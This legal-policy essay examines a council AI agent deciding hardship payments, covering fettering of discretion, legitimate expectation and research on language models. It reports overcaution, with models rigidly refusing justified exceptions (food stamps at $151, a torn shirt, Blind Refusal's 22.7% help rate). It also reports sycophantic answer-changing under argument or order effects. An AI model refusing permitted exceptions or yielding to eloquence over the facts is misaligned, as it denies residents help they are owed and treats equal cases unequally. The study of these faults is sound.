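Whether a label fetters an official in practice depends on how readily people defer to software, and experimental results on this vary. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with conflicting information. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, including in the third experiment, where the participants were civil servants.

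A field trial in Wisconsin also found little deference. Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, studied almost 1,900 criminal cases in which a judge had to set conditions for release before trial. The judge received a risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of the cases, and in the preliminary data it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions.

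Radiologists behaved very differently in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

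The difference may come from how hard the advice was to check. The Dutch participants had the conflicting information in front of them, and the judge had a case file and a hearing, but a radiologist has to find the evidence in the image. An officer who can read the resident's letter is more like the judge, but one who sees only an agent's summary is worse off than the radiologist, who has the whole image. None of these experiments tested an agent that writes the summary as well as the recommendation, so they may understate the risk.

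Working practices can help. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, lists the safeguards an Austrian court gave weight to when it considered whether a system's decisions were solely automated. They included training advisers to make their own assessment, checking results routinely and discussing them with the person concerned. For a hardship scheme, the discussion is probably the most valuable, because the resident can mention the funeral even if the summary left it out.

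### Approve or refer, but never refuse

The council could follow Canada's practice of automating only favourable findings. Its agent could pay any application that clearly meets the policy and send the rest to an officer, but it could never refuse one. The resident with £1,400 would then always reach an officer who could make an exception for her.

But approving an application is still an exercise of the council's power. Unless a statute lets software decide, the automatic payments have the same delegation problem as automatic refusals would. People seldom go to court over money they have received, so the problem would more likely emerge when an auditor questioned the payments, or when the council tried to disown one, as the tax office did in *Pintarich*. The Canadian models are less exposed to this problem than the council's agent would be, because an officer still has to clear the applicant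 for entry.

The agent could also fetter the discretion in an applicant's favour. Someone with £900 in savings and a large salary might meet every written condition, even though an officer would see a good reason not to pay. The agent should therefore refer anything unusual to an officer, whether it helps or hurts the applicant's case. It should also approve applications only for the full amount requested, because paying £250 to someone who asked for £400 refuses the other £150.

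Referral can harm people too. Hardship schemes often have a fixed annual budget. If the agent pays straightforward claims within minutes and the rest wait six weeks for an officer, the money may run out before the officer reaches the people who need an exception. Officers will also learn that every case they see is one the agent would not approve, so they may start to treat referral as a sign that the claimant is likely ineligible. The council could counter this assumption by also sending officers a random share of the straightforward cases, unmarked.

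The council would also need to know whom the agent refers. The agent may not class people who write poor English or have complicated lives as clear cases, and they would then wait longer than everyone else. Pinsent Masons cites the *Bridges* case of 2020, in which the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached their statutory duty to consider equality because they had not taken all reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software had been trained on unbiased data. A council that never compared referral rates and waiting times between groups could be open to a similar claim.

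Data protection law makes this harder to avoid, because its stricter rules on health data also apply to approvals that no officer reviews. The council could tell the agent to refer every application that mentions an illness, but then ill applicants would routinely wait longer for their money.

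## Do language models make exceptions when a case calls for one?

An agent that can approve applications or refer them, but never refuse, still has to notice when a case is unusual. An agent that drafts decisions must also treat the resident's letter about the funeral as a possible reason to pay her despite her £1,400. Researchers have tested how language models behave when a case seems to call for an exception to a rule, and have found two opposite faults. A model may stick to a written limit no matter how small the breach or how good the excuse. It may also change its answer depending on how well someone argues, or even which argument it receives first.

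### One dollar over the limit

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) put ten short scenarios to 303 people and thirteen models. Each scenario sets out a policy, describes a case that falls outside it, and asks for a yes or no. There are six versions of each scenario, which usually differ in how far the case breaks the policy. In the welfare scenario, a counsellor gives out food stamps, an American benefit for buying groceries. A family with a gross monthly income of $150 or less can have them today, while any other family may have to wait up to 45 days. Across the six versions, the family's income ranges from $400 down to $151.

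At $151, 79.1% of people would have given the family food stamps that day. When a friend wanted flour for a birthday cake and set a limit of $10, 92.3% would buy it at $10.01. But people were less willing to make an exception the further a case fell outside the limit. While 59.6% would deliver a pizza to a customer a hundredth of a mile outside the delivery area, 90.6% would refuse a customer who lived fifteen miles outside it.

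In many of the sixty combinations of scenario and version, the models refused almost every time, and the size of the breach made little difference. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all sixty combinations, Anthropic's Claude models in 58, Meta's Llama models in 55 and Google's Gemini models in 48. In one scenario, a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn, but the shop accepts only shirts in their original condition. OpenAI's o1 refused the return for that reason, whereas 72.7% of people would have processed it.

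The airline scenario is the closest to what a court would ask about fettering, because its versions differ in the passenger's reason. A passenger with a cheap ticket that does not allow changes wants to fly home early to say goodbye to their father, who is going on holiday in the least serious version and into a hospice in the most serious. Models were less flexible about the ticket than about the damaged shirt or running a red light to help someone on the pavement, the two scenarios where they were most flexible.

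### Can prompts or training make a model more flexible?

A council that found its agent too rigid would probably start by changing the prompt. DiSorbo and colleagues tried telling models to use a particular ethical theory, such as judging an action by its consequences. The models adopted the theory's vocabulary but mostly still refused to make exceptions. When told to consider consequences, GPT-4o refused to pay a cent too much for a friend's flour because doing so might upset the friend. It still refused when told to think about virtue instead, this time out of respect for the friend's wishes.

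Asking a model to reason in steps before answering helped a little. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between its refusal rate and people's fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the participants' answers, with or without their explanations. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

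| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes/no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. The GPT-4o results support this, especially as that model learned from only 50 explanations per scenario, compared with 303 yes/no answers. But Gemini did slightly better without the explanations, and the GPT-4o results cover at most half the scenarios because OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for the others.

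The improvement on unfamiliar scenarios is the most useful result for a public body, which cannot foresee every kind of exception. The fine-tuned models still refused more often as the breach became more severe, much as people did, so they had not simply become more lenient. However, a court might find the reasons they had learned weak. The fine-tuned GPT-4o nearly always bought the flour at $10.01 because it was only a penny more. That reason applies to everyone who misses a limit by a penny, so it is an argument about where to set the limit, not about the particular case.

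### Are newer models less rigid?

The newest models in the experiment date from 2025 and include Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. GOV.UK Chat was using Claude Sonnet 4 in October 2025, but the researchers asked that model each question only five times to save money. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026.

The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026). *Blind Refusal* tested 18 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, on 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules were fair, for comparison. The others were unjust or absurd, came from someone with no authority to make them, worked unfairly in practice, or were sound rules to which the user had a good claim for an exception. The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests where there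 was a good reason to break the rule. Where that reason was a justified exception, they helped only 22.7% of the time.

Many of the models recognised the problem but still refused. The model that graded the responses found that more than half of the refusals discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. The true share is probably lower, because human reviewers found less of this discussion in the sample they checked. Grok 4 helped most often with requests to break bad rules, at 58%, but it also helped with a third of the requests to break fair ones. A council that chose it for its flexibility would therefore get a more permissive model that was no better at telling good reasons from bad ones.

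These results don't transfer directly to a benefits agent. The users wanted to evade someone else's rule, whereas a council's agent applies the council's own policy, which the council is free to depart from. A model may refuse to help evade a rule because doing so could cause harm, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the models still refused 59.6% of the requests that needed no dangerous knowledge.

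*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) reports on sixty models in nine scenes where a user pushes the model to give way. Newer models held their position more often than older ones. Whether this benefits a public body depends on what the user says. A model should hold its position when a resident only repeats a demand, but it should reconsider when the resident adds a relevant fact, such as a funeral next week.

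### A rule's purpose, and sympathy for the person

Other researchers have found that a rule's purpose does affect how models apply it. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in March 2025, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked people and models whether someone had broken a rule. In one example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets disturbing customers. A blind man with a well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a customer with a naughty monkey violates the purpose but not the wording. Over five experiments with thirteen models, both wording and purpose affected the answers.

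The models' average answers also resembled people's. In one experiment with smaller models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the typical correlation with people's answers was about 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wording influenced the answers more than purpose did. The first group of models still weighed both wording and purpose in new examples written after their training had finished, so they were not just repeating published answers.

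The most recent of these experiments tested models available by early July 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with different amounts of computation for reasoning. Most did not answer differently when they reasoned for longer, although Claude Sonnet 5 put slightly less weight on the wording. This fits the small gain DiSorbo and colleagues got from step-by-step reasoning.

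A model could do well in these experiments and still refuse the resident, because Nunes and colleagues asked whether someone had broken a rule, not whether to make an exception. A model can avoid the conflict over the guide dog by deciding that the ban was never aimed at guide dogs. A savings limit is harder to interpret this way, because £1,400 is more than £1,000 whatever the limit is for. The model would have to accept that the resident is over the limit, see that her savings are already committed to a funeral, and conclude that this may justify paying her.

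In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but how sympathetic the defendant seemed did not. Sympathy had influenced the human judges at the margins, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. In another experiment, about which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute, the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges disagreed with one another and sometimes made errors.

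Posner suggested that this strength may also be a weakness, since law students are similarly rigid and few people would want them as judges. Posner and Saran argue, in a passage quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Norton, that human judges can depart from rules when following them would have bad results. How much this matters depends on the power being exercised. A judge in a criminal appeal arguably should ignore how likeable the defendant is, but a council running a hardship scheme often has to consider the facts that make an applicant sympathetic, such as a death in the family.

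### Rigid rules and ungrounded discretion

In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured rigidity and its opposite on one scale. They collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and documents. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments. One gives the court's actual decision, another applies the statute without regard to the circumstances, and the third relies on legal grounds that the record does not support.

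Suppose the usual sentence for a theft is twelve months in prison, but the court suspended it because the thief stole to feed her children. The rigid judgment would send her to prison for twelve months. The ungrounded one might acquit her under a defence of poverty that does not exist in law.

A model receives the evidence and the relevant law, but not the charge or the outcome, and produces its own judgment. The researchers then find which of the three written judgments has the outcome closest to the model's, based on the type of outcome, such as prison or a fine, and the length of the sentence. They measure length on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between one month and six counts for more than that between 60 months and 65.

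The lean score shows whether a model's misses are more often rigid or ungrounded. It is the number of rigid misses minus the number of ungrounded misses, divided by the total number of misses. A score of +1 means that every miss was rigid, and −1 means that every miss was ungrounded. The table gives the results for the 128 evaluation cases.

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the ungrounded judgment | Lean |
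|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 | +0.17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 | +0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |

The first four models are commercial, and their misses were mostly rigid. The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and their misses were mostly ungrounded. A council that wanted to keep applicants' letters on its own computers would probably choose an open-weight model, so invented grounds might be a greater risk for it than rigidity.

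The software around a model also affects how it decides. Tu and colleagues built a system in which separate agents establish each element of the offence before another agent applies the law. With this system, Qwen came closest to the court in 85% of cases, up from 55%, and its remaining misses tended slightly towards the rigid judgment. When the researchers removed the part that tracks the elements, the misses shifted back towards unsupported grounds.

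The commercial models usually reached the same outcome as the court, and that outcome often depended on the circumstances. This suggests that language models are not inevitably rigid. But these models had statutes and comparable precedents, and were asked to decide as a court would. A model with a one-line savings limit in its prompt might behave more like the models in the food stamp scenario.

The lean scores are also less certain than they look. GPT-5.6 missed only eight cases, so a few different results could change its score considerably, and Gemini's margin of error includes a lean in the other direction. The scoring doesn't take the model's reasons into account. A model that reaches the court's sentence on bad grounds still counts as agreeing with the court, and a model that reaches a different sentence may count as ungrounded for that choice alone. The cases were already public, so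 some models may have been trained on them, although the researchers changed the participants' names. All the cases were criminal, which makes them very different from a benefits officer's decisions.

### When eloquence decides

A decision-maker who is open to exceptions must be open to persuasion. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) start from this requirement, which they trace to the right to a fair hearing. A judge who has already decided the case cannot give a fair hearing, but always agreeing with the better speaker would leave the decision to the advocates.

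The researchers took fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so that good lawyers could defend either result. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. In each trial, a model acting as judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocate models. Since the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered.

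The stronger advocate won more often in all twenty judge set-ups, which included versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Its average win rate across all pairings was between 58% and 71%, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. In most set-ups the strongest was GPT-5.1 and the weakest was GPT-4o, an older model from the same company. If benefits agents behave similarly, an applicant could improve her chances by asking a newer chatbot to write her letter.

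Presenting the same two arguments in reverse order also changed the judge's decision. The rate ranged from 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 58% for GPT-5 nano, a small model with its reasoning set to the minimum. Random variation does not explain most of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the same result at least 95% of the time when it received no arguments, but reversing the order of the arguments changed its decision in 16% to 18% of trials.

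Another of their experiments is closer to the council's situation, because an applicant for a hardship payment has no opponent. A model first decided a case without arguments and then received a single argument against its decision. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their answers in fewer than a fifth of trials, whereas many smaller models did so in more than 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% to 18% of trials when the conversation did not include its first decision, and in 55% to 66% when it did. Suttle and Lillis link this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. If the council's agent behaved this way, residents who replied to a refusal would do far better than residents in the same circumstances who accepted it.

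These cases were unusually hard, so changing the answer was not always a mistake, and the effect is probably smaller in routine cases. The stronger advocates may also have won partly by making better legal points. To test this, the researchers had a model argue against itself and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. Better legal points therefore had some effect, but the experiment does not show how much of the stronger advocates' success they explain.

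Smaller changes in wording can also affect answers. Nunes and colleagues told models either that they had only four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for fifteen, although neither instruction changed how much computation the models did. In cases where someone had broken only the wording of a rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a breach 54% of the time under the four-second instruction and 70% under the fifteen-second one. The instructions did not affect two other models in the experiment.

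In *Street-Level AI* (2025), researchers asked models to prioritise homeless people for help, as a caseworker would, which is much like a benefits agency's work. The models were inconsistent when they had no explicit information about each person's risk. Their rankings also fitted poorly with established measures of vulnerability and predicted caseworkers' actual decisions poorly.

Under public law, a departure from policy needs a reason in the facts of the case, and how well an application is written is not such a reason. Suppose two residents each have £1,400 and a funeral to pay for. An adviser writes a polished page for one of them, and the other sends three misspelt lines with the same facts. If the agent recommends paying only the first, it is distinguishing between them by the quality of the writing, which has nothing to do with hardship. The council would be departing from its policy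 arbitrarily, even though it looked flexible. If the adviser's letter also mentions a debt that the other resident does not have, the agent may have good reason to treat them differently.

The same agent could be both too rigid and too easily persuaded. It might refuse a resident who mentions the funeral in one plain sentence and recommend paying another who argues about it at length. None of these experiments tested both faults with the same policy, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

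### Is human agreement the right yardstick?

DiSorbo and colleagues treat people's answers as the standard, but the majority view in a survey does not determine what is lawful. A counsellor who refuses the family with $151 may have acted lawfully if she considered their circumstances first, as the Board of Trade did over the gas cylinders. The 20.9% of participants who disagreed with the majority were therefore not necessarily wrong, and a model that agreed with them would not necessarily have fettered a discretion.

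The majority might have been the ones acting unlawfully. The scenario describes a limit on who can have food stamps today but not who set it. If the limit was set by an Act, the counsellor could not depart from it.

The participants were members of the American public recruited online, not benefits officers. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow the policy more closely. Each participant saw only one version of each scenario, so each percentage for people is based on only about 50 of them. Participants typically spent just under eleven minutes making and explaining ten decisions.

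People's judgements can be arbitrary as well. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) examined data that developers use to train models, in which people compare pairs of AI responses and choose the better one. These people had wide discretion and often used it arbitrarily. A council that fine-tuned its agent on officers' past decisions could have the same problem.

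The yes/no format also leaves out the response that might suit a government agent best. If the council has told its agent to apply the £1,000 limit and send unusual cases to an officer, the agent should pass on the resident's letter and point out the funeral rather than pay her on its own initiative. Someone with the legal power to make an exception can then consider one.

At least one model in the experiment, GPT-4o, suggested something similar. When it refused to buy the flour at $10.01, it proposed telling the friend about the price, and the friend, who had set the limit, could decide whether the extra cent mattered. DiSorbo and colleagues took each decision from the first word of the response, so they counted this as a refusal, just as they would have if GPT-4o had refused without proposing to tell the friend.

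## Can an assistant's answer bind the public body?

An agent that passes the resident's letter to an officer will probably also tell the resident something, such as that her application is complete or that the council normally pays when savings are set aside for a funeral. If the officer refuses her, she may want to hold the council to what its agent told her. English law sometimes allows this through the doctrine of legitimate expectation, under which a court protects an expectation that a public body created by a promise or settled practice.

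The leading case is *Coughlan* (1999). A health authority wanted to close the hospital where Ms Coughlan, a disabled woman, lived. According to Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*, she and seven other patients moved to a new facility, Mardon House, with an assurance that it would be their "home for life". The authority later decided to close Mardon House too, and the Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be an abuse of power.

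### What counts as a promise?

A promise creates a legitimate expectation only if it is "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The test comes from *MFK Underwriting* (1990), in which investors asked tax officials how the Inland Revenue would tax certain bonds. The Revenue later taxed the bonds less favourably than the answers suggested, but the investors lost their challenge. Lord Justice Bingham said that anyone who wants to hold the Revenue to an answer must disclose all the relevant facts, make clear they want a considered ruling, and explain how they intend to use it.

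Courts read a promise as the people who received it would reasonably have understood it. In *Paponette* (2010), the government of Trinidad and Tobago wanted minibus taxi owners to move to a terminal that belonged to a competitor, a public transport company, and assured them that the company would not manage or control them. Regulations then let the company charge them for every journey out of the terminal and decide who was fit to use it. The local appeal court thought the word "management" too vague to form the basis of a promise. The Privy Council, the country's final court of appeal, disagreed because the owners had always run their own businesses and would have understood that they could go on doing so.

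A general policy gives people much less to rely on than a promise made to them. Young (2021), in *Stuck at a Crossroad?*, describes a case in which prisoners had signed a document about home leave when the policy allowed leave after a third of the sentence. The Home Secretary later changed this to half. The Court of Appeal read the document as an ordinary prisoner would and found that it promised only to apply whatever policy was in force at the time. A public body can change its policy, but it must follow the current one unless it has a good reason not to, as *Mandalia* shows.

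### Who can make a promise for the council?

An officer's promise binds the council only if the officer had authority to make it, or if the council had made it appear that the officer did. In *Flanagan v South Bucks District Council* (2002), a council's representative agreed to settle a planning enforcement case. The Court of Appeal held that the representative could settle the proceedings but could not withdraw the underlying enforcement notice, so the other side had no legitimate expectation that the notice had been withdrawn.

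No British court appears to have applied this rule to software. A council that invites residents to ask an agent on its website about hardship payments could hardly deny that the agent has authority to explain the scheme. It could more easily deny that the agent has authority to award money, since few people would expect a call-centre worker to award them £400 over the phone. That argument weakens if the agent also takes applications and sends out award letters, because the resident cannot tell its letters from an officer's.

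Even an expert official may be giving only an opinion. In *R v East Sussex County Council, ex parte Reprotech* (2002), a company paid £5.7 million for a waste treatment business. The county planning officer had earlier advised that burning the waste to generate electricity would not need new planning permission, and a committee had passed a resolution that seemed to assume the same. The House of Lords held that neither bound the council. Lord Hoffmann said that planning officers generally help by giving such opinions, but everyone knows that a binding answer requires a formal application.

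The company also argued estoppel, a private law rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on. Lord Hoffmann rejected it because planning decisions affect people outside the conversation. The neighbours, the district council and the minister all had a right to take part in a formal decision, and a private conversation between a developer and an official would have bypassed them. He accepted that legitimate expectation resembles estoppel, but a court that protects an expectation must also consider the interests of the general public. He thought public law had already absorbed whatever was useful in estoppel and should now "stand upon its own two feet".

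### Promises the body had no power to keep

A public body cannot give itself new powers by making a promise. *Rowland v Environment Agency* (2003) concerned Hedsor Water, a bend in the Thames beside Josie Rowland's country house. For many years the river authorities had treated it as private, and a notice at a nearby lock described it as having "no public right of navigation, a unique situation on the Thames". The Environment Agency then announced that the public could use it. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *Rowland v Environment Agency* (2019), a summary from the chambers of one of the agency's barristers, the Court of Appeal accepted that Mrs Rowland had a legitimate expectation. But only a statute could end the public's right to navigate, so the court could not give effect to her expectation.

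Under this rule, many of the wrong answers that a government assistant might give cannot bind the public body. If an Act sets the age for a benefit at 66 and an agent tells a man of 64 that he qualifies, the department has no power to pay him, however clear the answer was. The council's £1,000 limit is different because it is only a policy. Legitimate expectation therefore matters most where the body has discretion.

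An agent may also lack powers that the council has. Young explains that English law does not protect a promise that is beyond the powers of the whole body, but can protect one that is beyond only the powers of the individual who made it. The resident might therefore be able to rely on an agent's promise, even if the rule against delegation prevented the agent from making the award, provided the council had given the agent apparent authority to make the promise.

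A promise can create a legitimate expectation even if the public body made it by mistake. In *R v London Borough of Newham* (2001), usually known as *Bibi*, a council had sent homeless families a standard letter promising them secure housing within 18 months. The council believed that the law required this, but a later House of Lords decision showed otherwise. The Court of Appeal held that the families still had a legitimate expectation, because the council had always had the power to give them secure tenancies and they should not suffer for its misunderstanding of the law. An agent that misreads a council's policy would make a similar mistake. However, courts are more forgiving of errors that a body corrects quickly, before anyone has acted on them.

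### When may the body break its promise?

Once someone has proved a clear promise, the public body normally has to justify breaking it. The Trinidad government lost *Paponette* mainly because it gave the courts no evidence of why it had made the regulations. The Privy Council would not assume it had a good reason, since that assumption would defeat every claim. But it accepted that some promises last only for a reasonable time. If an agent tells a resident in March that she will qualify, she might not be able to rely on that a year later.

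The court then decides for itself whether breaking the promise is fair, usually by asking whether doing so is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. It examines the decision more closely when the promise was made to one person or a few people, and less closely when the case involves broad political choices. Lord Justice Laws drew that distinction in *Begbie* (1999), a case about the abolition of state-funded places at private schools.

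The UK Supreme Court applied the doctrine of legitimate expectation in *Finucane* (2019). In 2004 the government had promised a public inquiry into the murder of Patrick Finucane, a Belfast solicitor, but a later government set up a more limited review instead. Lord Kerr found that the promise was unequivocal, but that ministers had broken it in good faith on genuine policy grounds, including the likely cost and length of an inquiry. Mr Finucane's widow therefore lost this part of her case.

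Lord Kerr also thought that a claimant need not have suffered by relying on the promise, since good administration does not allow officials to abandon promises on a whim just because nobody can show a loss. He did not need to decide the point, but Young reports that later Court of Appeal decisions have taken the same view. Reliance still makes it harder for the body to justify breaking its promise. Breaking it is less fair if the resident has paid a funeral director because the agent told her the council would reimburse her than if she has only just read the message.

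In *Bibi*, the court took a broad view of what counts as reliance. The families had not spent money or moved, but one applicant might have looked for housing elsewhere in the country if the council had told him the truth. The judges thought that demanding a concrete loss would put "the weakest in society at a particular disadvantage", since people with few choices often have to trust what officials tell them. Many people who ask about hardship payments are in that position.

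### Four answers an agent might give

Suppose the resident asks who can get a hardship payment, and the agent replies that people with savings below £1,000 usually can. This reply describes a policy, qualified by "usually", and does not address her own case. GOV.UK Chat's answers are mostly of this kind, so they are unlikely to create legitimate expectations about what anyone will receive. GOV.UK Chat belongs to GDS, but other bodies run most of the schemes it describes, so a council could reasonably object that GDS has no authority to make promises on the council's behalf.

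The position changes if the resident types that she has £1,400, all of it for her mother's funeral next week, and the agent replies that she qualifies because the council disregards money set aside for funerals. She has disclosed the relevant facts, as *MFK* requires, and received an answer about her own case. The council might object that she did not mention a life insurance policy that will cover the funeral. That objection would be strong if the agent had asked about insurance, but much weaker if it had not, because an agent that guides someone through a form chooses the questions. The investors in *MFK*, by contrast, had professional advisers and chose what to tell the Revenue.

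The agent might instead tell her that her application is complete and she need not send anything else. If an officer then refuses the application because a bank statement is missing, she has a strong case. The promise is clear and concerns something the agent was there to check, and she relied on it by not sending the statement. The council could also easily keep the promise by asking for the statement and deciding again. Only a deadline or requirement in the Act would cause real difficulty, because the council could not waive it.

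Promises about procedure are generally easier to enforce than promises about outcomes. In *Ng Yuen Shiu* (1983), the Privy Council held the Hong Kong government to its announcement that it would interview illegal immigrants from Macau who came forward and consider each case on its merits. If an agent tells residents that an officer will read every letter before the council decides, a court would probably require the council to keep that promise unless it had an overriding reason not to. A developer could easily put such a promise in a prompt to reassure people, without checking whether officers have time to keep it.

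Finally, the agent might tell her that she will receive £400 on Friday. This is specific and personal, like the promise in *Coughlan*, but the council could dispute the agent's authority to make it. It could also argue that it needs the money for people in greater hardship. An English court might well find that the resident had a legitimate expectation but only order the council to reconsider.

### Do disclaimers work?

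GOV.UK Chat links to its sources and shows new users a warning that it may occasionally be inaccurate. DSIT states in its transparency record that the tool "does not replace official advice". A court might treat these warnings as a relevant qualification that prevents a legitimate expectation from arising. A user who has just read that an answer may be wrong, and has a link to the correct page, cannot easily claim that GDS made her an unqualified promise.

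A disclaimer may not protect the public body, because the test in *Paponette* depends on how the recipient would reasonably understand the whole message. DSIT also calls the answers "personalised". A general warning on the first day of use may carry little weight against a specific answer several weeks later, especially if the linked page does not deal with the user's situation. Jasper Wong, writing in Counsel magazine about private law, argues that a human adviser who gives detailed paid advice should not escape all responsibility through a general disclaimer, and that similar principles should apply to chatbots.

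What the agent does probably matters too. A warning to check elsewhere makes sense for a tool that summarises web pages, but much less for an agent that has collected someone's documents, filled in her form and told her that it is complete, because she has nowhere else to check. The council could have the agent say that an officer has not yet reviewed the application and may ask for more evidence. That would be a clear and relevant qualification, and much more useful to her than a notice that AI can make mistakes.

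Some scholars argue that legitimate expectation exists to protect people's trust in officials. If so, a warning not to trust the assistant might seem to remove the reason for protecting its users. *Reimagining the Trust Conception of Legitimate Expectations* (Vitale, 2025) reviews criticisms of this theory, including Joe Tomlinson's. He points out that Ms Coughlan kept asking for reassurance, which suggests that she did not fully trust the health authority, but that this would hardly have changed the result. Likewise, a resident who doubts an agent's answer and asks it again is no less entitled to rely on the reply.

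### How often are the answers wrong, and do people rely on them?

GOV.UK Chat was 90% accurate in GDS's tests. If it was as accurate in use, about 1,500 of its answers to the first 15,000 questions from app users were wrong. Most of those mistakes may have been minor. DSIT's record describes GDS's tests of the tool, which use automated scoring, human reviewers and deliberate attempts to make it fail, but does not break down the errors by how much harm they could do.

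An answer can also be accurate but incomplete, and GDS measures completeness separately. For example, an agent may state the savings limit correctly but fail to mention that an exception is possible.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023) gives some evidence on reliance, although the chatbots it tested are now old. In November 2023 the team asked about 5,000 people in the UK to find answers on government web pages about health and a rent increase. Some had only the page, while others could also use one of four versions of a chatbot. About 40% of those who saw a chatbot sent it a message, and around half did when it filled the page.

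People with access to a chatbot scored lower overall than people without one, though those who used it scored higher. The researchers caution that these users may have been more diligent to begin with. One version of the chatbot explained the risks of AI, but this made no difference to trust. With or without the warning, 59% of people given a full-page chatbot agreed that AI is trustworthy, compared with 46% of people who had no chatbot. A warning may therefore protect the public body in court without making users more careful. However, the question was about AI in general, so the result does not show how many people would act on a particular answer without checking it.

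### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known case about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation.

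The case has no authority in English public law, and the claim differed from a judicial review. Mr Moffatt wanted compensation for careless information, whereas a claimant in judicial review cannot get damages just because the public body acted unlawfully. The tribunal also did not have to ask whether the airline had power to give him the discount or whether paying him would be unfair to others.

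Even in private law, English courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot's provider owes its users a duty of care. Wong thinks existing principles point towards such a duty, and that the provider's claims about what the chatbot can do are important evidence of its scope. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) reports a lawyer's view that fraud would be especially hard to prove, because nobody may have intended to mislead the claimant. British public bodies could learn from the tribunal's treatment of the chatbot in *Moffatt* as part of the airline's website. A council that argued its AI agent was responsible for its own statements would probably fail, as Air Canada did.

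### Does a promise fetter the council's discretion?

Holding a council to its agent's promise limits the council's discretion, which the rule against fettering is meant to protect. If the agent promised a resident £400, an officer who pays it only because of the promise has not considered whether the resident needs the money or whether others need it more. But if the council can ignore the promise, people cannot safely make plans based on what it tells them.

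In *Bibi*, the Court of Appeal held that the council had to consider its promise when it used its discretion. The council had never done so, and that alone made its conduct unlawful. The judges did not order it to house the two families, because it had made the same promise to 115 others and did not have enough homes for everyone in need. They left the council to decide again with the promises in mind, and to give reasons if it decided not to keep them. It could also consider other help for the families, such as money.

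In *Coughlan*, the court went further and decided for itself that the authority could not break its promise. The promise was made to a few people about something as important as their home, and keeping it would mainly have cost money. By contrast, in *Henry Boot Homes Limited v Bassetlaw District Council* (2002), a developer had relied on the council's behaviour and started building in breach of a planning condition. The Court of Appeal thought that legitimate expectations would be very rare in planning because of the effect on third parties, and noted that this developer knew the risks. A court is therefore most likely to limit a discretion when the promise was individual, the person had good reason to rely on it, and keeping it would not harm others much.

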